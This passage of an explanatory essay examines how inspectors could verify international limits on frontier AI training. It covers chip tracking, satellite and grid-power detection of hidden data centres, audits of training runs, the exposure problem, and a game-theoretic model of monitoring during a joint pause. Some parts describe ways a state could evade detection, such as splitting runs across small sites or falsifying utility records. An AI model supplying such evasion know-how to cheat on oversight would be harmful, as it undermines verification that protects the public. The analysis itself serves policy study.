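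| Audited clusters | Whether a training run matches its description | Runs on hidden chips, and well-faked records | Mostly still in development |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Small or disguised sites | Yes for satellites, partly for power |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Projects with loyal or frightened staff | Easy to set up |
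| Intelligence | Hidden chips and plans | Well-kept secrets | Yes |

Most of the other methods start from declarations, because inspectors need a list to compare with what they find. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) stresses that such self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks. A false declaration is also a violation in itself, so inspectors who find one undeclared building don't have to prove what its chips were doing.

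Proving that nothing is hidden is much harder than proving that something is, because finding one secret data centre is enough to expose a lie, but inspecting any number of declared ones can't rule out a secret one elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges.

### Finding hidden chips

New chips are easier to track. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. In the worst case, governments could stop production.

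Older chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which outsiders can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

Investigators could look for the data centres that house the chips. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a small building. In one analysis, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. This is weak evidence for an exact detection limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Deliberate concealment would make the search harder, and probably no one could rule out a hidden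 site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on the agreement's limit. Like the earlier examples, the table assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| Chips at the site | How it looks from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very hard to disguise | 7 hours | 29 days |
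| 10,000 | Unusual cooling equipment | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Much like a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 79 years |

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which would require inspectors to find sites that look like ordinary buildings. With a limit of 10²⁶, inspectors could concentrate on sites with thousands of chips. A looser limit is therefore much easier to verify, at least until better training methods force the parties to lower it.

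Electricity records could help find smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. The chips also run day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing time. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, looked for cannabis growers who were stealing about as much power per site. It compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

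A careful cheater would hide the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, finding such sites would take about 30,000 inspections a year, roughly as many as American workplace-safety inspectors carry out. That many inspections would be feasible, though expensive. But Parshall focuses mainly on private evaders and excludes sites that generate their own power. A government that wanted to cheat could falsify its utilities' records, so a method that relies on those records seems better suited to enforcing a treaty at home than to checking on a rival.

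A cheat could also split a training run across many small sites. Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁷ operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100s, spread over at least 1,250 sites of 16 chips each. Even if each site had only a 0.2% chance of discovery, independent of the others, inspectors would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. The technique is also immature; according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralized run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

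Plan A is a proposed deal between the United States and China. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, reports a colleague's rough median estimate that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert 0.5% of the world's computing power, or about 100,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. The writer puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or is on course to, at about 20%. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

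### Checking training runs and research

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to do this. A data centre records what each chip does, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match and the records account for nearly all the available chip time, too little unrecorded time is left for a banned training run.

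Limits on network connections would be simpler. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions mostly send text. Inspectors could therefore limit each group of chips to a connection fast enough to serve customers but too slow for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

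Most of the other technical methods are further from being ready. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority needed years of research. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that, without substantial engineering progress, a determined government could probably get around monitoring devices in or near the chips. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress was still recommending that someone build the first fully verifiable data centre.

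AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need to wait. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read messages, code and records of computer use. Companies already collect most of this information. Inspectors could also question staff and check which projects used the most computing power. Such inspections are one of the few methods that could enforce limits on research as well as on training, including a ban on AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

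The proposal is convincing for the companies that inspectors visit. But a secret project would be elsewhere, with its own staff and records, as the Soviet weapons programme was. AI Frontiers relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity data to find such projects, so its plan has the same weakness as the others.

People inside a secret project could reveal it, as the Soviet defector did. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and governments could start them without new technology. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The Soviet programme involved tens of thousands of people, yet outsiders had no proof for well over a decade, a delay far too long for frontier AI.

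Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but that evidence may not persuade anyone else. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) cites a senior American official who said that DeepSeek had used banned Nvidia chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew. In a treaty dispute, the United States couldn't prove its case without revealing its source.

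Under a milder agreement that let development continue but required safety tests, inspectors would need to confirm that the model a company tested was the one it later used. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both models inside a protected part of the chip that admits only approved code, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand tampering by a powerful state.

### When proof exposes secrets

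The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that verification often fails because a state must reveal enough about its weapons to prove that it is complying. If the same information would help a rival to attack or overtake it, the state may prefer an arms race. Better technology may not fix this problem. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of it in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

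Inspections of frontier AI seem especially likely to reveal information that a rival could use. To prove that a data centre isn't training a banned model, a government might have to show inspectors its code, network and power supply. The code could help a rival catch up, whereas counting missiles reveals much less about how to build them. Details of the network and power supply could help the rival plan a cyberattack or sabotage.

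AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal most of these secrets. Companies do struggle to protect them, but a thief gets only some of the files and may not know what is missing. An inspector with full access could see how everything fits together. The argument is also unlikely to persuade a government that has spent years trying to prevent such theft.

Plan A considers several compromises. It estimates that if companies published all their training code but kept model weights secret, outsiders would get about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, and a secret project could use about 38% of the progress. If a closed group of auditors released only filtered reports, the figures would be 40% and 24%. If the auditors released almost nothing, a secret project would still get 7% of the progress. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that governments would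 have to accept some leakage to know what the other side was doing.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Monitoring can be too weak to deter cheating or too expensive for the parties to accept. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates when a joint pause can avoid both problems. In its scenario, two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while they continue safety research. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement and the leader didn't respond.

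Catching up takes longer than the original lead because the follower makes 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. It must then rely on its own slower research.

In Gan's example, a country values survival at 1 and full control of the resulting AI at another 4. The two countries split control equally if they both pause or both race. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

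| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond (T) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds. If inspectors catch it in time, its rival restarts and both race, so it gets 1.0. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time is about 32% (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5).

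Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, inspectors would find evidence of a breakout in progress. With a response window of w months, the minimum is

ln((T − R) ÷ (C − R)) ÷ w = ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.032 findings a month.

At that rate, the first finding would take 31 months on average. Deterrence still works, because a cheater might be caught sooner and would lose a lot.

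Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the monthly rate of findings, so this minimum rate lowers it by 0.86. Pausing together instead of racing raises each country's payoff by 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, and neither country will accept monitoring that lowers it by more than that. The highest rate they will accept is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month. The minimum is below that, so both can gain from an agreement.

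But at the minimum level, a country that broke out anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The agreement is safe only if both governments value the outcomes roughly as Gan assumes and act on the odds. A leader who cared more about winning, or who underestimated the inspectors, might try to break out. To keep a breakout's chance of success below 10%, the parties would need 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times what they can afford. Even if they spent the maximum, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

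### Why time runs out during a pause

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and in Gan's model computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore catches up faster, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. This leaves less time to respond, so more monitoring is needed.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
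|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so at month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Their preference switches at month 18.9, when the window shrinks to 6.9 months. A fixed standard for inspectors would also fail, because inspectors who took ten months to discover a breakout would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

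Gan's date for the end of cooperation, month 18.9, depends heavily on the price of monitoring. At half the price, cooperation is possible until at least month 31.8, after which the calculation no longer applies because the pause would end before a cheat could catch up. At double the price, the countries never reach an agreement. Cooperation would also end earlier, at month 10.9, if the leader needed two months to restart its programme in response to cheating.

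The parties could gain time by sharing the benefits of safety research. If the follower did as much safety research as the leader, pausing would be safer and more valuable to both, and in the example cooperation would last until month 25.5. Limiting the number of new chips should help more directly, since the window shrinks only because computing power grows. It would also make inspections easier, because if inspectors can tolerate a hidden project with 1% of today's computing power, they can tolerate one with only 0.25% of the total once that total quadruples.

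All these dates come from illustrative numbers, and Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, but real evidence is often ambiguous or secret. Its monitoring cost covers only resources, not the exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. This probably makes the agreement look easier than it is, because inspections that helped the follower learn from the leader would also help the follower catch up.

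The threat to restart may not be believable either. In the example, a country that discovers a breakout does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting (0.6). But Gan also uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of danger, in which a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather let its rival win than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but monitoring becomes too expensive after month 10.4.

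Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes it. In the model, a follower that broke out at the start would pass the paused leader, but the leader would then restart and still reach the most advanced AI first. A breakout is therefore worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

### When the rivals are close

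If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and did all its own research, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, or 0.087 findings a month. Neither country would pay for that much, so they would not reach an agreement, though they could if monitoring cost half as much.

If the countries were equally advanced, one that broke out of a pause would be ahead immediately. The time others have to respond would then depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's example, a pause between equals is impossible if a six-month lead is decisive, but it can last until month 12.4 if the decisive lead is 12 months and until month 22.8 if it is 18 months.

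Roussel and colleagues found that equal rivals could sustain a joint pause more easily than unequal ones, but they didn't include secret cheating. When rivals are nearly equal, both can be more willing to stop, but each has less time to discover that the other hasn't. China's lag of about seven months is close to the six months in Gan's main example, but the time available to respond would shrink if China built up its computing power and relied less on American research.

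### When one country slows down without an agreement

A government that can't verify its rival's restraint might still regulate its own developers. In Gan's model, some forms of domestic regulation raise global risk because the rival keeps racing.

| Rule in the leading country | Risk of catastrophe if there were no rival | Global risk with a rival racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 65% | 97% |
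| Only older models may assist AI research | 68% | 87% |

Both rules slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable. The rival then narrows the gap while both countries have dangerous systems, and the rival does less safety research. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly. If the leader uses 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety, global risk falls to 41%.

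That result assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced AI somehow ends the danger from the other country's AI. If it doesn't, the global risk is 99% with no rule and 86% with the minimum shares. The leader's rule then does little good unless its rival also becomes more careful.
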